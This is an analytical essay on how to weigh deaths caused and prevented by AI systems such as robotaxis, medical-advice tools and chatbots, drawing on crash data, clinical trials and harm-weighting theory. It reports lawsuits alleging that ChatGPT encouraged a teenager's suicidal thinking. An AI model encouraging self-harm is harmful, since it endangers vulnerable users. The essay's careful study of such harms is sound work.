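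*LiveMedBench* (2026) compared the 100 cases on which each model did worst and found an average overlap between models of 0.24, which the paper calls low. This measure is the number of cases on both models' lists divided by the number on either list, so 0.24 means that two models shared roughly 39 of their 100 worst cases. Chance would produce less overlap than that on any test with more than about 260 cases. The models have some weaknesses of their own, but their failures are far from independent.

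Doctors may be a better check than another model. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, individual physicians named the correct diagnosis in 30% to 38% of the cases where a model failed to list it. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives a reason to expect this: doctors make mistakes because of tiredness and recent experience, while a model's answer can change when someone reorders the same facts. The paper also warns that models trained on medical texts may have learned doctors' bad habits, and recommends that hospitals test doctors and models on the same cases. A doctor who has come to rely on the system would be a less useful check than one who makes a diagnosis before seeing its advice.

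All these studies count ordinary mistakes on individual questions. None measures how often two systems develop the same rare fault in the same year, and rare faults could be more or less correlated than ordinary mistakes. For example, two companies' systems trained on the same flawed medical database might share a fatal error even if their everyday mistakes were quite different.

### Twenty systems instead of one

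Suppose the fictional country replaces its single medical-advice system with twenty, each serving a twentieth of the patients and each with a 1% yearly chance of a fault that kills 1,000 people. If the faults are independent, expected deaths are 600 + 20 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 800, the same as before. In the middle row of the table, half of each system's 1% comes from a flaw common to all twenty, and that flaw is counted as one accident.

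| | Expected deaths | Score with α = 1.2 | Yearly chance of some fault | Yearly chance that one fault kills 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One system | 800 | 2,050 | 1% | 1% |
| Twenty systems, half the fault risk in common | 800 | 1,720 | 10% | 0.5% |
| Twenty independent systems | 800 | 1,400 | 18% | 0 |

An official with an exponent of 1.2 still rejects the twenty systems, because they score higher than the baseline's 1,000. He would accept only a set of more than 625 independent systems, each with a fault that kills fewer than 32 people. The highest exponent at which the country should adopt the twenty systems rises only from about 1.07 to 1.10.

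The finance minister rejected the single system because he feared upheaval, but he prefers the twenty independent systems to the baseline. They score 0.9864 on his scale, and the baseline scores 0.9830. They also have lower expected societal harm than the baseline, so someone with his curve would adopt them whatever weight he gave to that harm. That no longer holds once the correlation between the faults reaches about 0.04. With his own weight of 0.6, though, the minister would still prefer the twenty systems until the correlation reached about 0.93.

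The interior minister, whose curve for societal harm levels off, prefers one system to twenty. One system scores 0.8897 on his scale and twenty score 0.8828, though he prefers either to the baseline. His preference is reasonable if people treat each fault as a warning about every system. Suppose the government responded to any fault by suspending all twenty for two years, which would cause 400 deaths. An 18% yearly chance of a fault would then add roughly 70 expected deaths a year, compared with 4 for the single system. The government could avoid most of those deaths by suspending only the faulty system, but it would need good evidence that the other nineteen did not share the fault.

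Dividing the patients among systems changes how the deaths are grouped but leaves the expected number at 800. The country could instead pay for a second system to check the first one's advice. Suppose the second system also has a 1% chance of the fault, and prevents the 20,000 deaths the fault would cause in the first system unless it has the fault too. If the two faults are independent, expected deaths fall from 800 to about 600. If their correlation is 0.59, as it was for the small models' errors, the second system has the fault about 59% of the time when the first does, and expected deaths fall only to about 720. So even a risk-neutral official needs to know how closely the two systems' faults are linked to decide what the second system is worth.

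## How many deaths do today's AI systems cause and prevent?

The example assumes that the medical-advice system prevents 500 deaths a year and causes 100. For a real system, somebody has to measure both numbers against a baseline. Driverless cars come closest to allowing this, because people drive the same streets and crashes are recorded for both. Researchers have often measured the accuracy of medical AI but rarely its effect on deaths. Nobody knows whether chatbots cause more suicides than they prevent.

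### Driverless cars and human drivers

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has the largest record. On September 24, 2026, it reported that its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. It calculated that they had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. It calculated a 95% reduction in crashes that seriously injured or killed someone.

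Those are the company's own figures. The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that car insurers fund. Its preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas between 2021 and 2024.

| Comparison | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Reduction |
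|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, crashes serious enough to report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (95% interval 60–75%) |
| IIHS, injury crashes | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68–89%) |
| Waymo to March 2026, injury crashes | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% |
| Waymo to March 2026, serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 94% |

Deciding what counts as a crash is the hard part of such a study. Until June 2025, American rules made operators of driverless cars report almost any contact, including a scrape in a car park, while human drivers often don't report even crashes that hurt people. Teoh and colleagues read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Only 22% of the driverless incidents met that standard, even with the doubtful cases included. This judgment is subjective, but it doesn't account for the lower rate of injury crashes. Nobody knows whether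 anyone was hurt in seven of the Waymo crashes, but if all seven are counted as injury crashes, the rate is still about 72% below the human one.

Waymo handles under-reporting differently. According to the methodology on its safety data page, it raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes not reported to police. Without that adjustment, its 82% reduction would be about 73%. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Partly for this reason, its benchmark for San Francisco is 7.25 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' figure for human drivers in the wider urban area is 1.27. Both methods favour the driverless cars, but the gap between the benchmarks is a reason to be careful about quoting a single percentage.

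Insurance claims avoid the problem of police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for drivers in general. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have features such as automatic braking, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The reduction in injury crashes has also stayed stable as mileage has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an 80% reduction at 7.1 million miles, close to the latest figure of 82%.

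Some of the benefit comes from having fewer people to injure, since nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied were empty. Robotaxis also add traffic when they drive empty between passengers. If each mile people used to drive became two robotaxi miles, an 82% reduction per mile would be a 64% reduction per trip. The benefit would disappear at about five and a half robotaxi miles for each mile replaced, ignoring any effect of congestion on other drivers.

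These findings don't apply to driverless cars in general. Waymo is the only operator that publishes enough mileage data for such a comparison, its cars stayed off freeways during the period Teoh and colleagues studied, and another company's software may be far worse. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track in Michigan, and found that it crashed about 1,000 times as often per mile as an average human driver (*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, 2026). In the institute's announcement, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey limited his conclusion to Waymo's cars "on a limited scale".

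### Why deaths are harder to compare

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same places would average about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance, so they would have a one-in-three chance of having none.

We can work out how many miles would be convincing. Let p be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−np). At 95% confidence, a statistician rules out any p that would give a record this clean less than 5% of the time. Since e^(−np) falls to 0.05 when np is about 3, the upper bound on the death rate is:

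p < 3 / n

RAND, an American research institute, asked in a 2016 report whether test driving could ever prove driverless cars safe. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* quotes the report's figure of 275 million miles, which is 3 divided by the human rate at the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

The human rate has since risen and fallen back to about where it was. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's (NHTSA) *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) gives 1.10 for 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, but the National Safety Council's *Preliminary Semiannual Estimates* give 1.12 for the first half of the year, so it is too early to say that the rate has fallen below 1.

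Waymo's 270 million miles are therefore almost enough for the test, but only if nobody died. *Data*, a news article from Tucson, Arizona, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him and drove away. Nothing in the description suggests the Waymo caused his death, and he might also have hit a car with a human driver. But the human death rate includes people who die through their own mistakes or a third party's, so a fair comparison has to include him too.

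| Human rate per 100 million miles | Million miles needed with no deaths | With one | With two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (early 2026) | 303 | 479 | 636 |
| 1.10 (2025) | 272 | 431 | 572 |
| 2.2 (fatal crashes per driver's mile in Waymo's areas, 2021–2024) | 136 | 216 | 286 |

The last row uses Teoh and colleagues' data and counts fatal crashes instead of deaths. It is probably the fairest row for Waymo, because it leaves out freeways and counts a two-car crash once for each car, as a company's own record does. With one fatal crash in 270 million miles, Waymo would pass in that row and fail in the other two. With a second fatal crash, it would fail in all three.

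A car can fail this test and still be much safer than a human driver. With half the human death rate, it would have only about a 22% chance of driving 272 million miles without a death. Proving a modest improvement takes many more miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate of 5 billion miles to demonstrate a 20% improvement, though it argues that RAND and others used a bell-curve approximation that works badly for small numbers of crashes.

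Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so their rate can be compared with that of human drivers sooner. Waymo's figures to March 2026 imply about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, where human drivers would have had about 50. Allowing for chance, that suggests a reduction of between 82% and 99%. It would be surprising if a car that avoids so many serious injuries caused more deaths than a human driver would. But Waymo reports serious injuries and deaths together, and a rare software fault could kill people in ways that the injury record doesn't predict.

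Driverless cars must have saved few lives so far. At the national rate, crashes involving human drivers would have killed about three people over 270 million miles, so even a perfect fleet would have saved only about that many.

### Nineteen experts compare four policies

Crash records describe the driverless cars on the road now, but a government has to decide how to allow more of them. In *Toward a rational and ethical sociotechnical system of autonomous vehicles* (2021), Dubljevic, List and colleagues had 19 experts from engineering, computer science, philosophy and public policy score four options: no driverless cars, unregulated driverless cars, regulated cars that anyone may own, and regulated cars that only commercial fleets may own. The experts rated 13 harms and eight benefits, and the researchers weighted the ratings and added them up.

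The experts rated regulated fleets best on both harms and benefits. They gave the existing system, with only human drivers, the highest total for harm, above even unregulated driverless cars. They expected the largest improvement for people who cannot drive, such as those with poor eyesight.

Adding the scores assumes additive independence, and nobody tested that assumption by asking the experts to compare gambles. The list also counts some deaths more than once. It includes road deaths and injuries to other people as separate harms, and fewer pedestrian deaths as a benefit, so one pedestrian's survival can improve an option's score in several places. Most of the experts were also authors of the paper, and the experts saw the group's earlier answers before rating the options again, which makes their agreement less impressive. The study is useful as a list of what is at stake besides deaths.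 Its ratings of harm are opinions from 2020, before there was much driverless mileage to learn from.

### Medical AI

A correct diagnosis saves a life only if doctors act on it, the treatment works, and the patient would otherwise have died. Suppose a system corrects 1,000 wrong diagnoses. If doctors act on 60% of the corrections, treatment works in half of those cases, and 5% of the patients it helps would otherwise have died, the system prevents 15 deaths, but a study of its accuracy would measure only the 1,000 corrections.

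People can still make bad medical decisions when they use a system that performs well on its own. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave about 1,300 people descriptions of medical problems and asked what was wrong and where to seek help. The language models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 35%, and did no better than people who used whatever sources they liked. Participants using the models often left out important details or didn't recognise the right answer among several suggestions.

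Doctors may use such advice better. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, reported on nearly 40,000 patient visits. An AI system checked the clinician's decisions in some of them. Clinicians with the system made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to doctors who reviewed the records. The share of patients who later said they didn't feel better was 3.8% with the system and 4.3% without it, but chance could explain that difference.

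Cancer screening has larger trials. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by two radiologists as usual. In results published in 2026, 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group had a cancer diagnosed between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the other group. The trial showed that AI support was no worse, and the 12% difference in its favour was within the range of chance. The rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings is a better guide to survival than the number found at screening, because some cancers found early would never have killed anyone. Measuring the effect on breast cancer deaths will take many more years.

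One trial, published by Chin-Sheng Lin and colleagues in 2024, measured deaths among nearly 16,000 hospital patients in Taiwan. An AI system read each patient's electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and for one group of patients it warned doctors when it predicted a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in that group had died, compared with 4.3% in the other, or about seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The 95% interval for the relative reduction ran from 1% to 30%, so the true benefit could be large or close to nothing. The trial tested one narrow tool, so a chatbot that answers any medical question would need its own trial.

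Such a trial would need about 785,000 people in each of two groups for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit of the fictional country's medical-advice system, which, excluding the shared fault, reduces deaths from 100 to 60 a year per million users. Even then, it would probably miss the shared fault. The Taiwanese trial could be much smaller because its patients were about 400 times as likely to die.

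No country has a register of deaths caused by bad medical advice from an AI system. If a patient stays at home because a chatbot said their pain was harmless, and then dies of a heart attack, the death will usually be recorded only as a heart attack.

### Chatbots and suicide

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that was about 1.2 million people a week. The estimate is rough because, as the company warned, such conversations are rare and hard to detect. OpenAI also reported that a new version of its model replied as desired in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. These figures measure what people typed and how the model replied, not how many people died.

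Lawsuits describe individual deaths in detail. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking over months of conversation. OpenAI denied causing his death and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Other families brought similar cases that November. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, agreed to settle several cases. One was over the death of a 14-year-old boy, but the settlement doesn't establish what caused his death.

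An AI system causes a death only if the death would not have happened without it, so a death that follows a conversation with a chatbot was not necessarily caused by the chatbot. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. If a chatbot's 800 million weekly users died by suicide at that rate, there would be about 72,000 suicides a year among them, even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Many of those people would have told the chatbot how they felt shortly before they died, because people in distress talk about their feelings to someone or something that answers.

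The same arithmetic shows why the danger can't be dismissed. The chatbot would cause 720 deaths a year if it raised the risk by 1%, and prevent 720 if it lowered the risk by 1%. Nobody could tell from news reports and lawsuits which was happening, because they would describe some terrible conversations in either case, and the people who decided to live would rarely be in the news.

Epidemiologists have a formula for the share of deaths in an exposed group that would not have occurred without the exposure. If RR is the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it, then:

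share caused = 1 − 1 / RR

A relative risk (RR) of 2 means that the exposure caused half the deaths among exposed people, and an RR of 1.2 means it caused one in six. The formula gives an average, so it can't identify which deaths the exposure caused. A transcript can help, since it can show whether a chatbot talked a person out of telling their family or repeated a helpline number. But nobody has a reliable RR for chatbots. People who discuss suicide with one are already at higher risk than other users, so comparing the two groups would wrongly attribute some of that existing risk to the chatbot.

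Controlled studies have measured milder outcomes than death. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology measured loneliness and emotional dependence in a four-week randomised experiment with about 1,000 ChatGPT users. Heavier users tended to be lonelier, but participants chose how much to use it, so heavier use may not have caused the loneliness. In a trial of Therabot, a chatbot designed for therapy, symptoms of depression fell more among people who used it than among people on a waiting list, but the trial had only 210 participants. In a survey of about 1,000 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, 30 said without prompting that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. Their reports are a reason to take the possible benefit seriously, although the survey had no comparison group and could not include anyone who had died.

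Any estimate of chatbots' net effect on deaths today should be a range that includes both net harm and net benefit. Developers could narrow that range because they hold the conversations. With strict privacy protections, researchers could link those conversations to death records and compare deaths before and after a change to the model.

### What incident counts miss

Without such data, people often fall back on databases of AI incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) shows how little can be learned from a raw count. It compared driving incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, with 23.4 million driverless test miles in California. The number of incidents rose very slightly over time while the number per mile fell, but chance could explain either trend. The average was 1.67 incidents per million miles. The paper also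 gives a rate for human drivers of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, with the caveat that the two rates aren't really comparable because the incidents include near misses and come from places outside California.

Official reports, by contrast, include too much. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 reports to NHTSA, which described 977 separate incidents. After they removed those that weren't crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, 736 remained, and a reasonable person would have reported at most 159 of those to the police. Using the first number would overstate the count of such crashes by a factor of ten. NHTSA also raised its reporting threshold in June 2025, so a later fall in reports may not mean that cars have become safer.

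For chatbots and medical advice, under-reporting is probably the bigger error, because a family may never learn that a relative asked a chatbot about chest pain, whereas a car crash leaves wreckage and usually a witness. No incident database records the deaths that a system prevented, so an official who relied on one would see the people the medical-advice system kills but none of those it saves.

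### The deaths that a delay would cost

Waiting for better evidence also causes deaths. With the invented figures, an average of 200 more people die for each year that the fictional country postpones the medical-advice system. RAND made the best-known version of this argument, about driverless cars. In RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modeled how quickly the cars might spread and improve in 500 scenarios. In each, they compared allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer.

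Deploying autonomous vehicles early saved more lives than waiting in nearly all scenarios over 15 years and in all of them over 30 years, according to passages quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*. Over the longer term, it could save hundreds of thousands of lives. In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, Kalra calls waiting for flawless cars "a clear example of the perfect being the enemy of the good."

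NHTSA estimates that 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025 (*Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*). If driverless cars drove a fifth of all miles and were 10% safer than human drivers, they would prevent about 730 deaths a year. If they were 75% safer, they would prevent about 5,500. Most of the benefit therefore comes from later, safer cars, and early deployment matters mainly if it brings them sooner. RAND assumed that it would, because driverless cars improve with driving experience.

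That assumption is the weakest part of the argument. Suppose a country that waits gets the 75% cars in five years, while a country that deploys at once gets them in seven, because companies with a product on sale feel less pressure to improve it. Over the seven years, the country that waited would save about 5,900 more lives. If both countries got the better cars in year five, deploying at once would save about 3,700 more lives than waiting. Waymo's experience is some evidence for learning on the road, since its record has stayed good while it expanded to new cities. But Waymo expanded gradually, and its cars had already reduced injury crashes by far more than 10%, so its experience is weak evidence about a country that deploys barely better cars everywhere.

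A second objection is that nobody could recognise a 10% improvement in time. If proving a 20% improvement in the death rate takes billions of miles, a regulator who approves a car as "10% safer" may be approving one that is 10% more dangerous. If those cars drove a fifth of all miles, the mistake would cause about 730 more deaths a year instead of preventing that many. But data on injury crashes accumulate faster, and a regulator can limit the number of cars until the evidence improves, so gradual deployment is a better policy than either of RAND's two extremes.

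Bad early crashes can also delay the safer cars that would come later. Teoh and colleagues note that a single crash was enough to end the driverless programme at Cruise and at Uber, whose test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. If a backlash postponed the 75% cars by a year, 5,500 more people would die. A year of early deployment that saves 730 lives is therefore worthwhile only if it adds less than about a 13% chance of such a delay. In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves (2017) ask how to trade small early risks against larger later gains, and that calculation should include public reaction.

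Road deaths are also falling for reasons other than driverless cars. American road deaths fell by about 2,600 between 2024 and 2025, more than three times the number that cars 10% safer than human drivers would prevent in a year, and there were far too few driverless cars to explain the drop. A government that wants fewer deaths soon could focus on speed limits, safer junctions or automatic braking. RAND compares introducing driverless cars early with introducing them late, so its study doesn't show whether either is the best use of the money.

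Early deployment would also kill people who would otherwise have lived, and some would say that a death the car causes should count for more. Even if every death counts the same, the argument against delay requires a measured benefit to multiply by the years of waiting. Waymo's injury record provides one for its own cars in the cities where they operate. A company that offers a general medical chatbot has no such figure, so when it says that each month of delay leads to more deaths, it is assuming what a trial would have to establish. The argument also works only for systems whose worst possible failure is limited. If a system might kill everyone, a few months of lost benefits would be weighed against the chance to learn more about that risk.

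## Does a death the system causes weigh the same as one it prevents?

In the argument against delay, every death counts equally. The medical-advice system is expected to cause 300 deaths a year and prevent 500, for a net 200 lives saved. But the 300 are different people from the 500, and each of them would have lived if the country had not deployed the system. The difference also matters in practice, because a family can sue over a death the system caused, while the people it saved may never learn that they were in danger.

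Let m be the weight of a caused death, measured in prevented deaths. The system leaves 500 misdiagnosis deaths and causes 300 others, so its weighted total is 500 + 300m. That is below the baseline's 1,000 only if m is less than 5/3. An official who thinks causing one death is as bad as failing to prevent two should therefore reject the system.

A higher weight also lowers the chance of a shared fault that the country can accept:

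| Weight of a caused death (m) | Highest acceptable yearly chance of the fault |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 1.5 | 1.17% |
| 2 | 0.75% |
| 3 | 0.33% |
| 5 | 0 |

At m = 5, the 100 separate deaths that the system causes cancel out its whole benefit, even if the fault can never happen.

### Two treatments with the same death rate

An example in *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) suggests why someone might want m above 1. A disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Either way, 20% of patients die. Richens and colleagues say that doctors still favour Treatment 1, because it never kills anyone who would have recovered without it. Treatment 2 does that to 10% of patients, since half of the people it kills would have survived the disease.

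They define counterfactual harm as how much better off a person would have been under a default action, such as no treatment. Benefit is how much worse off the person would have been. Benefit minus harm always equals the net effect, which is 30% for both Treatment 1 (30% minus 0) and Treatment 2 (40% minus 10%). To favor Treatment 1, a chooser can multiply the harm by 1 + λ, where λ (lambda) is the chooser's "harm aversion". So m is 1 + λ, and the medical-advice system passes if λ is below 2/3. *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates* (2025) shows that limiting the share of people harmed similarly corresponds to putting extra weight on harm.

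A trial cannot measure the 300 and the 500 separately, because nobody can see what would have happened to the same patient under the other option. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) explains that a trial can only put bounds on how many people a treatment harmed. Suppose a perfect trial showed 1,000 deaths without the system and 800 with it. The system might have prevented 200 deaths and caused none, or it might have saved all 1,000 people who would have died without it but killed 800 others. In the first case the country should adopt it whatever m is, and in the second only if m is below 1.25. An official whose m is below 1.25 can therefore decide from the trial alone, but one with a higher m needs to know more.

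Investigating individual deaths would help, since a doctor can often tell whether the advice was wrong. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) shows that statistical assumptions can also narrow the range, such as the assumption that no hidden trait of a patient makes the outcome certain. But an official who relies on such an assumption has to defend it, because a trial that measures only deaths may be unable to confirm it.

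### A penalty for mistakes traceable to the AI

The organisation that deploys a system may not use the right moral weight, whatever that is. Lehner and Yeo (2025), of the American research organisation MITRE, model this in *When is using AI the rational choice?* with illustrative numbers for a hospital that uses AI to look for cancer in medical images.

Of every 1,000 patients, 200 have cancer. A clinician working alone finds 145 of these cancers, and a clinician with the AI finds 160. False alarms fall from 180 to 160. The model gives each result a value: 2 for finding a cancer, −10 for missing one, −1 for a false alarm and 1 for a correct all-clear. The average value per patient is:

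With AI: 0.16 × 2 − 0.04 × 10 − 0.16 × 1 + 0.64 × 1 = 0.400

Without AI: 0.145 × 2 − 0.055 × 10 − 0.18 × 1 + 0.62 × 1 = 0.180

So the AI more than doubles the value of the results. Lehner and Yeo then add a second value for cases where the AI changed the decision. This value counts only if somebody finds out, so they multiply it by the probability of discovery.

| What the AI changes | Patients per 1,000 | Chance of discovery | Extra value if discovered | Effect on the average |
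|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a cancer the clinician would have missed | 25 | 1% | 5 | +0.00125 |
| Misses a cancer the clinician would have found | 10 | 80% | −30 | −0.24 |
| Avoids a false alarm | 90 | 1% | 5 | +0.0045 |
| Raises a new false alarm | 70 | 10% | −2 | −0.014 |

Together, these effects reduce the hospital's total by 0.24825, from 0.400 to 0.15175. Its total without the AI is 0.18, so the hospital is better off refusing a tool that finds 15 more cancers in every 1,000 patients.

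Nearly all of the penalty comes from the 10 cancers that the AI causes clinicians to miss. A missed cancer usually leads to a review, and the reviewers may conclude that the clinician would have found it if she had ignored the AI. She may then face a complaint for giving up her own judgment, followed by a lawsuit. Nobody reviews correct diagnoses, so with these numbers the hospital hears of 32 harmful misses for every extra cancer detection that somebody credits to the AI.

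The penalty makes the hospital act as if m were 3. The hospital loses 12 points when it misses a cancer instead of finding it, going from 2 to −10. When the AI is to blame, it expects to lose another 24 points, which is 80% of 30. The total of 36 is three times the loss without the penalty. A company with the same incentives would not deploy the medical-advice system, because 500 + 300 × 3 is 1,400.

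### What happened to Cruise

Lehner and Yeo's real example is Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In September 2023, Cruise published a study of its cars in San Francisco, which reported that they were at fault in 94% fewer crashes than human ride-hail drivers. About a week later, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked them into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi stopped, but then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath. It travelled about 20 feet and reached 7 mph, according to the suspension order from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2023).

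California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Hull and Welch (2023) reported in *GM’s Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles* that Cruise then grounded its whole driverless fleet to "earn public trust". General Motors gave up on robotaxis about a year later. Lehner and Yeo's explanation is that a human driver would not have dragged the pedestrian, and that this one mistake outweighed a good overall record.

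The regulator's own reasons were broader. The order says Cruise met officials the day after the crash and showed them a video that ended when the car first stopped. The officials learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video ten days after the meeting. Cruise said it had shared the footage promptly. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists both misrepresented safety information and unsafe performance as grounds for the suspension. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that the suspension followed several other recent crashes and growing public opposition.

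The Cruise case is a poor test of how much the public minds a harm that a human driver would have avoided. A regulator that can't trust a company's account of one crash has good reason to doubt its statistics on all the others. The crash was also evidence about the whole fleet, since every car might respond the same way with a person trapped underneath.

### A reason not to deploy, or a distorted incentive?

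The penalty matters to the hospital because it includes lawsuits and bad press, and a manager who ignored those would be doing her job badly. For a government that cares about patients, most of the penalty distorts the hospital's incentives, because it depends on which mistakes people notice. If the hospital documented a quarter of the extra cancers that the AI found, and each still earned 5 points of goodwill, its total would rise to about 0.182 and it would be right to use the AI, even though no patient's diagnosis would have changed.

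Some of the penalty may reflect a harm that the government should count. If news of an AI's mistake makes people avoid screening, some of them will die of cancers that a doctor could have treated. Those deaths and any wider societal impact belong in the forecast, not in a separate penalty.

The same distortion can protect a bad system. Lehner and Yeo discuss COMPAS, an algorithm that American courts use to predict whether offenders will reoffend. When someone released on parole commits a serious crime, it is hard to know what the parole board would have done without COMPAS, so the algorithm escapes blame. If a more accurate algorithm replaced it, anyone could calculate what COMPAS would have recommended and publicise the cases where the new algorithm did worse. Lehner and Yeo suggest giving parole boards both recommendations, so that the old algorithm's mistakes are visible too.

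Abolishing the penalty altogether would go too far, because a hospital that was never penalized for the AI's mistakes would have less reason to look for them or to question a company's claims about the benefits. It would be better to give hospitals credit for the cancers found as well as blame for the cancers missed.

In one of Lehner and Yeo's simulations, clinicians accept the AI's confident findings of cancer but ignore its confident all-clears. The AI then hardly ever causes a missed cancer, and the penalty almost disappears. When the AI and the clinicians tend to disagree, patients gain an average of 0.066 points with this approach, compared with 0.078 if clinicians accept confident answers of both kinds and 0.041 if they accept everything the AI recommends. Explaining the AI's reasoning improves the results further but brings back the penalty, because a persuasive explanation of a wrong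 answer can lead a clinician to abandon the right one.

The medical-advice system could work similarly, telling people to see a doctor but never to stay at home. Suppose this cautious version prevents 240 deaths a year and causes 60. Expected deaths are then 820, slightly more than the original system's 800. An official with m = 1 should choose the original, but one whose m is between about 1.08 and 4 should choose the cautious version. Above 4, the baseline is better than either.

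### Harm compared with what?

A weight on caused deaths is only as clear as the idea of causing harm. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, define it using a default utility, d, which is the level of well-being that it is reasonable to expect in the situation. If an action causes an outcome, the harm to a person is:

harm = max(0, min(d, utility of the alternative outcome) − utility of the actual outcome)

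If several alternatives are possible, the harm is the largest of these differences. Their example is a waiter who expects a 20% tip on a $100 bill. If the customer has only $5 and leaves it all, she hasn't harmed him, because no better outcome was possible. If she has $30 and leaves $20, she hasn't harmed him either, although he would have liked the other $10. But if she has $5 and leaves $1, she harms him by $4.

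If survival has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, the choice of default determines whether minimising harm favours deploying the medical-advice system. Suppose the default for every patient is survival, because patients are entitled to a correct diagnosis. Deploying the system then harms the 300 people it kills, and refusing to deploy it harms the 500 people it would have saved, so minimising harm favours deployment. If each person's default is instead whatever would happen without the system, refusing harms nobody, and minimising harm rules out the system however many lives it saves.

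Beckers and colleagues object to using no treatment as the default in the two-treatment example. They argue that a doctor who treated nobody would then harm nobody, so letting half the patients die would seem better than Treatment 2. This objection works against someone who only minimises harm, but it is weaker against Richens and colleagues, who weigh harm against benefit. Under their rule, Treatment 2 beats no treatment unless λ is above 3.

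The two groups also disagree about causation. Richens and colleagues count a death as caused only if the patient would otherwise have lived. Beckers and colleagues also count patients whom Treatment 2 kills before the disease would have, which raises the share it harms from 10% to 20%. They say Treatment 1 harms 16%, because it leaves some people to die whom Treatment 2 would have cured. Whether to count deaths that would have happened anyway could also matter for the medical-advice system. Suppose 50 of the 500 patients it fails to save die because of its own bad advice, but would have died from a doctor's different mistake. If those deaths count as caused, the highest acceptable m falls from 1.67 to 1.57.

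### Why adding up expected harm can mislead

Adding up each person's expected harm, the obvious way to measure harm to a society, can miss how that harm is distributed. Beckers and colleagues give an example of two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. Under one policy the victims are effectively random, but under the other they all belong to a poor minority. The total harm is the same, yet most people would feel very differently about the two policies.

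Their solution is to list in advance the groups that a policy should not single out, and to add a fixed penalty if a group's average harm exceeds the population's by more than a set amount. If the 1,000 victims all came from a group of 10,000, the group's average harm would be 0.1, compared with 0.01 for everyone. This makes the concern explicit, but the penalty is crude. One more victim can trigger all of it, and if it is large enough, any policy that spares the listed groups will rank above one that triggers it, however many other people the first policy kills.

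Beckers and colleagues also allow an analyst to adjust small probabilities to match how people treat them. In their example, driving at the speed limit carries a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident per trip, and driving at 80% of the limit halves it. Most people would still want a driverless car that drives at the limit, as if the extra risk were zero. Over 10 million trips, though, that extra risk comes to five deaths. Treating it as zero may describe a passenger's choice well, but a manufacturer that sets the speed of every car shouldn't do the same. Beckers and colleagues accept that policymakers have to decide how far to follow people's actual reactions.

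### The case for equal weight

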